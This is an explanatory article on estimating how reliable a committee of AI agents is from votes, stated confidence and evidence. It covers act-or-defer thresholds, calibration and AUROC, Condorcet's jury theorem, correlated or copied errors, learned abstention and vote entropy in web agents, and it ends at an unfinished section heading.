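# Estimating the reliability of a committee of AI agents from disagreement, confidence and evidence

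## What a committee's reliability estimate is for

A committee of AI agents is a group of AI systems that each judge the same question, with a fixed rule, usually a majority vote, for combining their judgements into one decision. Most of these systems are large language models with access to tools. The question might be which of four exam answers is right, whether a patient's record meets a clinical standard, or whether a piece of software is fit to ship. Some committees consist of copies of one model, others of different models, and some let their members argue before voting.

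Each agent contributes up to four pieces of information. Its vote is the option it picks. Its stated confidence is the probability it reports for its own answer. Its evidence is any facts and sources it cites. Its mandate is the objective or duty the designers gave it in advance, such as security, cost or compliance. The mandate is an input to the agent, but it is included here because a vote is hard to interpret without it.

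Whoever runs the committee then faces a choice in every case: act, meaning carry out the decision, or defer, meaning pass the case to a human or to further checks. The reliability estimate serves that choice. It is the probability that the committee's decision in this particular case is correct, given the signals the committee produced:

*r* = Pr(decision correct | votes, confidences, evidence, mandates)

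*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity of nearly this form. In its experiments, three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. The method averages the agents' probabilities and reduces the debate to two numbers, the probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. It then estimates how often the leading answer is correct given those two numbers. Unlike *r* as defined above, this estimate does not condition on evidence or mandates.

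Somebody also has to define "correct" in a way that a person can check afterwards. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding whether a company can deploy an agent, requires a written test of success for each kind of work. For its clinical audits, the main test is whether the agent's verdict matches the reference verdict. A stricter test also requires that the agent made no disqualifying error along the way. The same agent would have a different *r* under each test.

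### Five agents and a software release

In a hypothetical example, five agents review a software release. Four approve it, with confidence 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The fifth, assigned to check security, rejects it with confidence 0.90. The majority decision is to approve. Acting on that decision means shipping the release, and deferring means having an engineer look at it first. The approval counts as correct if the release runs for thirty days without a rollback or a security incident.

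Vote disagreement, or how far the votes are from unanimous, should show how contested this release is, although agents that tend to make the same mistakes can be unanimous and wrong. The agents' stated confidence, and how much it varies between them, should show whether the lone objection is a mild doubt or a firm judgement against the release. Evidence consistency should show whether the four approvals rest on separate findings or on one test report cited four times. Mandate tension, the disagreement that remains when all the agents accept the same facts, should show whether the security agent has found a flaw that the others missed or gives more weight to a risk they all know about.

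The votes and confidences give three candidate values for *r*, and nothing in the case itself shows which is closest. Four votes out of five give 0.80, and the mean of the five stated confidences is 0.84. The security agent's 0.90, however, is confidence in rejecting, which on the simplest reading means it gives the release a 0.10 probability of being sound. The mean of the five agents' probabilities that the release is sound is then 0.68. Each is a score that could become a reliability estimate once somebody has compared it with the outcomes of past cases.

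### One decision, not an average

Suppose the committee has already judged 100 releases and was right about 88 of them. Its average accuracy, 88%, is a sensible *r* only for someone who has not looked at the votes. Perhaps the committee was unanimous on 60 releases and right about 58 of those, and split on the other 40 and right about 30. Then *r* is about 0.97 for a unanimous decision and 0.75 for a split one.

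Chatrath and colleagues measured how much this matters for single agents, using 750 clinical audits and 16 systems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a combined accuracy of 76% with human reviewers, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues note that a comparison at one target is noisy, because many systems state only a handful of distinct confidence values and the available thresholds can overshoot. Still, across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones.

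Repeatability is also different from correctness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task and scored the consistency of the outcome as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes and five failures both score 1, while three successes out of five score 0.04. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) likewise notes that an agent that is confidently wrong can agree with itself as reliably as one that is right. If the release committee were run again and split four to one again, that would show that the procedure is stable but provide little evidence about the release.

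Any *r* is also limited in what it can reveal about a single case. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) presents a design fiction in which five smart objects watch over a fourteen-year-old boy. The objects notice skipped meals, late nights and fewer messages, report confidence between 70% and 90%, and vote four to one to alert his parents. In the first version of the story, the boy is being bullied and is depressed. In the second, he has taken up a computer game with his friends. The observations and votes are the same in both versions, so no formula that uses only those signals could tell them apart. *r* can only estimate how often decisions with similar signals turn out to be correct. Adding more signals divides past cases into more closely matched groups but leaves fewer cases in each.

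### When to act

Let a correct action gain *G*, a wrong one lose *L*, and deferral cost *d*. Acting then has an expected value of *rG* − (1 − *r*)*L*, and deferring has a value of −*d*. Acting is better when

*rG* − (1 − *r*)*L* > −*d*

Collecting the terms in *r* gives *r*(*G* + *L*) > *L* − *d*, and so

*r* > (*L* − *d*) / (*G* + *L*)

If a bad release loses nine times what a good one gains (*G* = 1, *L* = 9) and deferring loses nothing (*d* = 0), the threshold is 0.90. All three candidate scores for the release are below it, so the committee defers whichever one is right. With *L* = 3 the threshold falls to 0.75, and the decision depends on which score the committee uses. It ships if the score is 0.80 or 0.84 and defers if it is 0.68.

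The rule also shows the value of using *r* instead of average accuracy. At a threshold of 0.90, a committee that uses only its average accuracy of 88% never acts and gains nothing. If it acts on the 60 unanimous decisions and defers the rest, it gains 58 from correct decisions and loses 18 from wrong ones, for a net gain of 40 with the same agents and votes.

The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should refuse to answer, and several recent proposals for language models are special cases of it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only above a confidence *t*, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9, as in the release example. (At *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026)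 sets the penalty at 4, which makes the threshold 0.8. One scheme in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. Because declining earns points (*d* = −0.4), the threshold is 0.70 instead of the 0.50 it would be if declining scored 0.

Most of the difficulty hides in *d*. Deferring usually means that a person decides, and the person can be wrong too. If the reviewer is right with probability *h* and each review costs *k*, then deferring is worth *hG* − (1 − *h*)*L* − *k*, and the condition for acting becomes

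*r* > *h* − *k* / (*G* + *L*)

The committee should act when its reliability exceeds the reviewer's reliability minus an allowance for the cost of the review. In the release example, *d* = 0 corresponds to a free reviewer who is right 90% of the time. A free reviewer who is right 99% of the time would raise the threshold to 0.99. Chatrath and colleagues assume a reviewer accuracy of *h* = 0.9 in their main analysis, but they warn that the true accuracy may depend on the threshold, because the cases that reach the reviewer tend to be the hard ones.

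The rule only needs *r* to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates contained significant error.

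Telling agents the threshold may not replace the estimate, because small models respond to the wording of the prompt and hardly at all to the number. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Larger models may do better. Moon recounts that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

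This is a fair reason to apply the threshold outside the agents, where raising it can never increase the share of cases acted on. But an external threshold doesn't correct a bad estimate. When Moon fitted the models' self-assessments to one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the external threshold at 0.75 did worse than the abstention line alone.

### Checking the estimate against outcomes

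Trust in an estimate comes from checking it against known answers, first on a calibration set of past cases used to fit the estimator or set its threshold, and then on further cases not used in the fitting. The table shows ten such further cases, again invented, in order of *r*.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
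| Decision | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

Calibration means that estimated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the decisions with *r* = 0.8 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the cases into bins by *r*, takes the gap between average *r* and the share of right decisions in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. If the ten cases are split into a top five and a bottom five, the top five average 0.92 and four (80%) are right, a gap of 0.12. The bottom five average 0.60 and three (60%) are right, a gap of zero. The calibration error is therefore 0.06. With bins one tenth wide, the same ten cases give 0.15. Having only ten cases exaggerates the problem, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that even in serious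 evaluations the choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between *r* and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and lower is better. The squared difference is 0.0004 for case 1 and 0.86 for case 3, a confident mistake. The average over all ten cases is 0.203. An estimator that always gave 0.70, the overall share of right decisions, would score 0.210 and have a calibration error of zero. Lin and colleagues use this kind of constant estimator to show that calibration alone is not worth much, since giving every case the same estimate doesn't help anyone choose which cases to defer.

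That second ability is discrimination, and its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher *r* than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong decisions make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong. The right decision has the higher *r* in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. Ranking each pair by coin flip would give 0.5 on average, and the constant estimator also scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

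Calibration and discrimination need different remedies. If an estimator is overconfident but ranks cases well, using past outcomes to relabel its outputs (changing 0.93 to 0.80, for example) fixes the calibration and keeps the order. This relabelling can't improve a poor ranking. That is a problem because Rabanser and colleagues, who studied models from early 2024 to mid-2026, found clear gains in calibration in the recent ones but uneven gains in discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on a customer-service benchmark, but on a general-assistant benchmark it did not noticeably improve and got worse in some of the newest models. *System Switch* (2026) shows the practical effect in an offline test where a fast model passes its least confident decisions to a slower, reasoning one. For the two most accurate models without task training, using confidence to choose which decisions to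 pass on was no better than choosing at random.

Once a threshold is set, coverage is the share of cases on which the committee acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. At a threshold of 0.90, the committee in the table acts on cases 1 to 4 and gets one wrong, so its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is 25%. At 0.94, it acts on two cases and gets both right, so its coverage is 20% and its selective risk is zero. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, acting on the first four cases gains 3 and loses 9, which is worse than deferring every case. The average *r* of those four cases was 0.94, but the share of right decisions was 0.75. With so few cases, this could be bad luck, and telling bad luck from a bad threshold requires statistical methods for certifying thresholds.

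Published error rates do not all use the same denominator. Wang and colleagues report a wrong-action rate, which is the number of wrong actions as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, their committee acted on 84.4% of cases and was right on 96.4% of those, so its selective risk was 3.6% and its wrong-action rate was 3.0%. The two rates are close when the committee acts on most cases, but they can differ widely when it defers often. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the committee acted on only 27.9% of cases, and its selective risk was 11.1% while its wrong-action rate was 3.2%.

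## What theory says a vote can reveal

Votes are the simplest signal a committee produces, and the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about their reliability, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. It also assumes that each member is right with the same probability *p*, above one half, and that members err independently, so learning that one was wrong gives no information about the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists two conclusions: the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and this probability approaches 1 as the group's size approaches infinity.

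With three agents and *p* = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five agents and 97.4% with 21.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, defend the first conclusion but call the infallibility of huge groups an artifact of unjustified premises. They also see a tension between the two premises, competence and independence. This tension could affect AI agents, because models that learned from much the same text will often be right for the same reasons and will be wrong together where that text is misleading.

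### From the theorem to a single vote

The theorem gives an average over all the votes that could occur. The same assumptions give the probability that one particular vote is right.

Suppose *h* agents vote for an answer and *k* vote against it. If the answer is correct, *h* agents were right and *k* were wrong, and the probability of that pattern is *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^*k*. If the answer is wrong, *k* agents were right and *h* were wrong, and the probability is *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^*h*. Dividing the first by the second gives

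(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*h* − *k*)

If both answers were equally likely beforehand, this ratio is the odds that the majority answer is correct. For *p* = 0.7 the base is 7/3. A 5–0 vote has a margin of five, so the odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 0.986. A 4–1 vote has a margin of three, which gives odds of 12.7 to 1 and a probability of 0.927. A 3–2 vote gives 0.70, the same as asking one agent, because two votes on each side cancel.

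| Accuracy of each agent | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.884 | 0.771 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.700 |
| 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.800 |

At *p* = 0.7, the committee votes 5–0 in 17% of cases, 4–1 in 39% and 3–2 in 44%. Averaging the three probabilities that the majority is right, with those weights, gives the theorem's 83.7%. With the act-or-defer threshold at 0.90, this committee should act on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and defer on 3–2 votes. If its agents were right only 60% of the time, it should never act, so somebody has to measure *p* on past cases before using the votes to decide whether to act.

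The formula also shows that reading four votes out of five as a probability of 0.80 is correct only if each agent is right about 61% of the time. The philosopher Christian List stresses in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that, on Condorcet's formula, neither the size of the group nor the proportion in the majority matters once the margin is known. A 5–0 vote and a 55–50 vote are equally good evidence, although one is unanimous and the other is nearly tied. Within a committee of fixed size, the margin, the majority share and the entropy all rank votes in the same order. When the number of voters changes from case to case, these rankings can differ, and the margin is the one to use.

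The formula makes several simplifying assumptions, and each can change the result. One is an even prior. If nine releases in ten are sound, a 4–1 vote to approve is right with odds of 12.7 × 9, or a probability of 0.991, while a 4–1 vote to reject is right with odds of 12.7 / 9, or a probability of 0.585. The formula also assumes that all agents are equally accurate. Suppose the prior is even, but the four agents that approved the hypothetical release are each right 60% of the time and the security agent is right 90% of the time. The four approvals multiply the odds by 1.5⁴ = 5.1 and the rejection divides them by 9, so the release is sound with probability 0.36 and the majority is probably wrong.

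The formula also assumes, less obviously, that *p* is the same for every question. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example in which half the questions are hard (*p* = 0.51) and half are easy (*p* = 0.89), so average accuracy is still 0.7. For five agents, that mixture lowers the reliability of a 5–0 vote from 0.986 to 0.954, of a 4–1 vote from 0.927 to 0.776 and of a 3–2 vote from 0.70 to 0.56. Split votes lose the most because they come mainly from the hard questions, where the agents are close to guessing. Putting a model's benchmark average into the formula therefore tends to overstate how reliable a vote is.

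### When the agents copy one judgement

Mixed difficulty makes votes weaker but leaves them in the same order. Copying can change the order. As an illustration, suppose that with probability 0.3 all five agents repeat a single judgement, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently, each with accuracy 0.7. Nobody can see which of the two happened. A unanimous vote can now arise in four ways:

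| Source of the 5–0 vote | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (probability 0.3) | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.090 |
| Independent judgement (probability 0.7) | 0.7 × 0.7⁵ = 0.118 | 0.7 × 0.3⁵ = 0.002 |
| Total | 0.328 | 0.092 |

The probability that a unanimous vote is right is 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.092), or about 0.78. A 4–1 vote can't come from copying, since copying always produces five identical votes, so it is still right with probability 0.927. At a threshold of 0.90, the committee should therefore ship the release when exactly four agents approve it, but call in an engineer when all five do.

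This reversal can occur with far less than 30% copying. If *c* is the probability of copying, a 5–0 vote becomes less reliable than a 4–1 vote once *c* / (1 − *c*) exceeds *p*²(1 − *p*)². The threshold is a copying rate of about 4.2% at *p* = 0.7 and about 2.5% at *p* = 0.8. It is lower for more accurate agents because their 4–1 votes are stronger evidence.

The reversal, in which a 4–1 vote is more reliable than a 5–0 vote, requires that either all the agents copy or none do. If the example is changed so that, with probability 0.5, four agents chosen at random copy one judgement while the fifth judges for itself, a 4–1 vote may be just one judgement against another. It is then right with probability 0.71, while a 5–0 vote is right with probability 0.88, so the unanimous vote is again more reliable. The copied judgement also has to be fairly poor. If all five agents copied a source that was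 right more than 92.7% of the time, a 5–0 vote would never be less reliable than a 4–1 vote, however often they copied. The dissent must also be a real judgement. If a designer orders one agent to object every time, the resulting 4–1 votes are not evidence that the other four worked independently.

The two copying examples have the same individual accuracy and the same pairwise correlation between agents' errors, 0.3, yet the votes rank in opposite orders. Measuring how often pairs of agents err together is therefore not enough to interpret a vote. *More, better or different?* (2024) shows that positive pairwise correlations lower the majority accuracy its theorem can guarantee, but it also gives a case where the majority is always right while the guarantee shrinks to zero. Sasahara and colleagues construct a three-agent panel with individual accuracy 0.7 and a pairwise correlation of about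 0.52 whose majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for independent agents. All three agents are right with probability 0.5, exactly two with probability 0.3 and none with probability 0.2, so a 2–1 vote is always right and a unanimous one is right only 71% of the time.

### Unanimity as a sign of failure

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies a hidden fault that pushes every observation towards the same answer. Its simplest case is a hypothetical Roman pot, equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element the test detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

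The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. After five positives in a row the probability peaks at about 0.95, and each further positive lowers it. After twenty it is about 0.62, and it eventually falls to 0.5. A British pot should fail the test now and then, so a long unbroken run is better explained by contamination. Contamination is worse than copying because a contaminated result contains no information about origin. With copying, a unanimous vote still contains one real judgement, so its reliability can't fall below 0.70.

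The same calculation applies to police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues took error rates from an experiment with eyewitnesses and supposed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges found him guilty. The rule makes statistical sense in their model, but they warn that the judges talked to one another and that the exact curves are unlikely to be right.

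They conclude that a decision rule may need an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. Whether a committee of five needs one depends on how common the fault is. On the figures for the pot, five positives out of five still give a higher probability than four out of five, about 0.95 against 0.92, because a 1% fault rate is too low to matter with so few tests. It would matter with twenty samples from one model. The result also assumes that the fault destroys all the information. If contaminated pots still tested positive slightly more often when they were British, the probability would dip and then climb back towards 1 as unanimous positives accumulated.

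People acting on a unanimous vote may not make this correction themselves. In *Too Good to Be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2024) designed an online experiment in which individuals or groups of three made decisions from signals that could be correlated. In the results, published under the same title in 2026, participants performed poorly when too much evidence on one side could mislead, and groups did about as well as individuals.

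### Why larger panels disagree more

If unanimity can be a bad sign, it helps to know how much disagreement a healthy committee should show. Sasahara and colleagues worked this out for *K* independent agents with the same accuracy *p*. They count a panel as visibly divided when there are at least two votes on each side, so a lone dissenter doesn't count. Writing *q* for 1 − *p*, the probability of visible dissent for four or more agents is

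1 − *p*^*K* − *Kp*^(*K*−1)*q* − *q*^*K* − *Kq*^(*K*−1)*p*

The four subtracted terms are the chances that all the agents are right, all but one are right, all are wrong, and all but one are wrong.

As the panel grows, the share of agents who are wrong settles close to *q*, so reliability and the probability of visible dissent both approach 1. The majority of a large panel is almost certainly right because *q* is below one half. The number of wrong agents also keeps growing, since *q* is above zero, so the chance that fewer than two are wrong approaches zero. With 20 agents of accuracy 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, and there is still visible dissent 61% of the time.

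Whether the chance of a correct majority or the chance of visible dissent approaches 1 faster depends on *p*. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(*pq*))^*K*, and the chance of a near-unanimous panel shrinks roughly like *p*^*K*. The two rates are equal when *p*² = 4*pq*, which gives *p* = 4/5. Below 4/5, the chance of a near-unanimous panel shrinks faster, so visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. With ties broken by a coin flip, this first happens at 6 agents for *p* = 0.6, at 14 for *p* = 0.7 and at 32 for *p* = 0.75, and it never happens when *p* is 4/5 or higher.

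A committee can be worth having even if its agents' accuracy is below 4/5, because a divided panel can still be right. With 14 agents at *p* = 0.7, the panel is both divided and right 89% of the time. The margin formula, not the 4/5 boundary, is the way to judge a particular split. The majority of those 14 agents is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6, so it is correct to trust the close vote less.

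The 4/5 boundary also doesn't apply to average accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues describe a panel in which half the agents have accuracy 0.999 and half have 0.55. The average, about 0.77, is below 4/5, yet a correct majority was more likely than visible dissent at every panel size they checked, up to 400 agents.

The formula is more useful as a baseline. If a committee splits less often than the formula predicts, its agents may be making the same mistakes. An operator can count splits without knowing the right answers, although estimating *p* requires some labelled cases. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 agents at *p* = 0.7 whose errors had a common cause. Independent agents would be visibly divided 95% of the time, but the simulated panels were divided 82.5% of the time when the hidden variable that drove the errors had a correlation of 0.2, and 63% when the correlation was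 0.5. The rate of unanimous mistakes rose from about one question in twenty million for independent agents to one in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and one in 66 at 0.5.

These results come from simulations, and a shortage of splits can have other causes. In the example with five copying agents, unanimous votes rise from 17% to 42% of cases, which an operator would notice. But the mixture of easy and hard questions gives 31% without any copying, because agents agree on easy questions. Some kinds of dependence produce extra splits. Sasahara and colleagues give an example of a four-agent panel with positively correlated errors that splits two against two 40% of the time, compared with 26% for independent agents. They therefore recommend adjusting for difficulty and unequal accuracy before treating too few or too many splits as evidence of dependence.

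Their formula also assumes that the agents vote without seeing one another's answers. When agents talk first, they may agree because of the conversation. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which simulated peer agreement led language models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone.

### Agents that learn when to abstain

Some agents are worse than chance at a given kind of question, and a committee would do better without their votes. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, extends the jury theorem to agents that learn for themselves whether they are worse than chance. *N* agents answer questions over *T* rounds, each with a new question and two possible answers. The first *T* − 1 rounds are practice, and after each one, every agent learns whether its private answer was right. In the last round, each agent either votes or abstains,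 and the majority of the votes cast decides. A tie counts as a failure.

Each agent has a fixed accuracy *p*ᵢ and a changing belief about it, represented by a beta distribution, a standard way of turning a count of successes and failures into a probability distribution for an unknown rate. The agent's confidence is the probability it assigns to its accuracy being above a critical level such as 0.5. It votes only if this confidence exceeds a threshold, or gate. An agent that starts with no opinion about its accuracy and gets three practice questions right and two wrong has a confidence of about 0.65, so it would vote if the gate were 0.5 and abstain if it were 0.75. This confidence describes the agent's record on questions of this type, so it is the same for every new case, unlike the stated confidence an agent reports for a particular answer.

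The theorem gives a minimum for the probability that the final majority is right. Let *v*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* votes. When it does, it adds 1 to the count with probability *p*ᵢ and subtracts 1 otherwise, which comes to 2*p*ᵢ − 1 on average. The expected lead of the correct answer is therefore

*M* = Σ (2*p*ᵢ − 1) *v*ᵢ

and the probability of a correct majority is at least

1 − exp(−*M*² / (2*S*)), where *S* = Σ [(*T* − 1)(2*p*ᵢ − 1)² + 4]

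*S* limits how far the actual lead can differ from *M*. One practice result can shift the forecast of the final lead by at most |2*p*ᵢ − 1|, and one final vote by at most 2. *S* is the sum of the squares of these limits. The bound holds only if *M* is positive. The formula squares *M*, so without this condition a committee expected to lose would appear to have the same guarantee as one expected to win.

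Karge tested the bound in simulations, using simulated agents rather than language models. Half the agents had an accuracy of 0.35 and half 0.75. Each setting had 2,000 runs, with 19 practice rounds before the vote. Committees with a gate of 0.5 did better than the same agents without one, and better than a committee whose members all had the average accuracy of 0.55. This held even when the strong agents started with pessimistic estimates of their own accuracy and the weak agents with optimistic ones. A very strict gate made results worse because strong agents then abstained too.

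Abstaining improves accuracy a lot, but the guaranteed lower bound on that accuracy is weak. With 50 agents and a gate of 0.5, an agent of accuracy 0.75 votes about 99% of the time and an agent of accuracy 0.35 about 9% of the time. By a rough normal approximation, the chance of a correct majority is above 0.99, compared with about 0.73 if everyone votes. The bound for the same committee is 0.17. Raising it to 0.90 would take about 600 agents, so the bound has no practical use as a reliability estimate for a committee of five. Karge calls it a worst-case bound and reports that the simulated success rates were well above it.

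In this work, "collective hallucination" means only that the majority of the committee accepts a false statement (a false positive), whether or not any agent invented a fact. Its probability is at most exp(−*M*² / (2*S*)), which is 0.83 for the committee of 50.

Karge also proves that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, provided that average accuracy stays above one half by a fixed amount and every competent agent has at least some minimum chance of voting. The proof works if all agents face the same gate, but it can fail if their gates differ. For example, if agents of accuracy 0.75 voted only a tenth of the time and an equal number of agents of accuracy 0.35 always voted, both conditions would hold, but the majority would usually be wrong.

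All of this assumes that agents err independently, and Karge leaves correlated agents and tests with language models to future work. This kind of abstention would not help the copying committee. Its five agents each have a true accuracy of 70%, so after enough practice they would all pass a gate of 0.5 and vote, and their unanimous decisions would still be right only 78% of the time.

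## Experiments on vote disagreement

Experiments usually measure disagreement with one of three numbers, each calculated from the share of agents behind each answer. Majority share is the largest of these shares, even if it is below one half. Margin is the largest share minus the second largest. Vote entropy is

*H* = −Σ *s*ₐ ln *s*ₐ

where *s*ₐ is the share of agents that chose answer *a*. It is zero for a unanimous vote and grows as the votes spread over more answers.

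Four of five agents approved the hypothetical release, so the majority share is 0.8 and the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or three votes out of five. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 with natural logarithms and 0.72 with base 2, so an entropy threshold is only meaningful when stated with its base.

Once there is a third option, such as shipping the release to a few customers first, the three measures can rank votes differently even when the committee's size is fixed.

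| Vote | Majority share | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

Majority share rates 3–2 and 3–1–1 votes as equally reliable, margin rates 3–1–1 higher, and entropy rates 3–2 higher. Suppose that independent agents are right 60% of the time, that their mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong options, and that all three options are equally likely to be correct before the vote. The leading answer is then right with probability 0.73 after a 3–2 vote and 0.82 after a 3–1–1 vote. Margin ranks the two votes correctly here because it accounts for the weaker support for each rival answer when the dissenting votes are split.

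In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well two of these scores separate right decisions from wrong ones. They built 20 agents by combining each of four small open models from 2024 and 2025 (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) with each of five prompts. The table gives the AUROC on five benchmarks, averaged over five ways of letting the agents communicate.

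| Benchmark | Majority share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Disagreement is therefore informative about reliability, but how informative depends heavily on the questions. When majority share was used directly as the probability that the answer was correct, its average calibration error was 0.18. Recalibrating it on separate validation questions reduced the error to 0.07 and left the AUROC unchanged at 0.73.

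### Web agents that vote on every step

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, used votes at each step of longer tasks. Their agent clicks, types and scrolls in a web browser. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b proposes several next actions, and the agent carries out the most common one. All the voters are thus samples of one model, given the same page and history.

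Failed runs had higher entropy and lower margins than successful ones, and the gap widened at later steps. These are averages over many runs, so they don't show how well entropy would separate individual tasks that fail from those that succeed. Failure may also cause part of the gap at later steps. Once an agent has made the decisive mistake and reached the wrong page, it has no obviously good next action, so its votes split.

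Lee and colleagues then added an arbiter, another call to the same model that looks at the page and chooses one of the proposed actions. On tasks with low average entropy (0 to 0.3), the arbiter did worse than majority voting by a net 4.4%. On tasks with higher entropy, it did better by 4 to 6%. In one low-entropy failure, the agent was looking for meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which was correct because the category was further down the page. The arbiter clicked on "Pantry Staples" instead, and the task failed.

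They also counted such overrides in 495 runs on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks with automatic success checks. Runs succeeded 46.9% of the time when the arbiter never overruled a vote with a margin above 0.7, 35.0% when it did so at least once, and 29.6% when it did so at least twice. Task length could explain part of this difference, since a longer run offers more chances for an override and more chances to fail in other ways. The comparison by entropy is better evidence because it tests the arbiter against majority voting on tasks of similar entropy.

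Under the act-or-defer rule, these results favour keeping the vote's decision at low entropy and deferring to the arbiter at high entropy.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a method that calls the arbiter only when the vote is close. With five proposals per step on WebArena-Lite, majority voting succeeded on 42.4% of tasks, and calling the arbiter at every step succeeded on 42.8%. Calling it only when the vote margin fell below 0.5 succeeded on 47.9%, about nine tasks more than majority voting. That threshold was the best of several tried on the same tasks, and the average success rate across those thresholds was 45.6%. With the threshold kept at 0.5, the method also beat majority voting on two other models, by 1.8 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 6.1 on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

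All these measures depend on deciding which votes count as the same. One proposal might end a task with the answer "N/A" and another with "Not found", and a program that compares text would record a disagreement. On GoBrowse, an easier set of web tasks, splitting votes this way lowered success from 83.3% with one proposal per step to 80.1% with 32. Lee and colleagues therefore used another language model to merge equivalent actions before counting. A committee that gives free-text answers needs a similar step, and mistakes in it will raise or lower the measured entropy.

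### Separate attempts at a software fix

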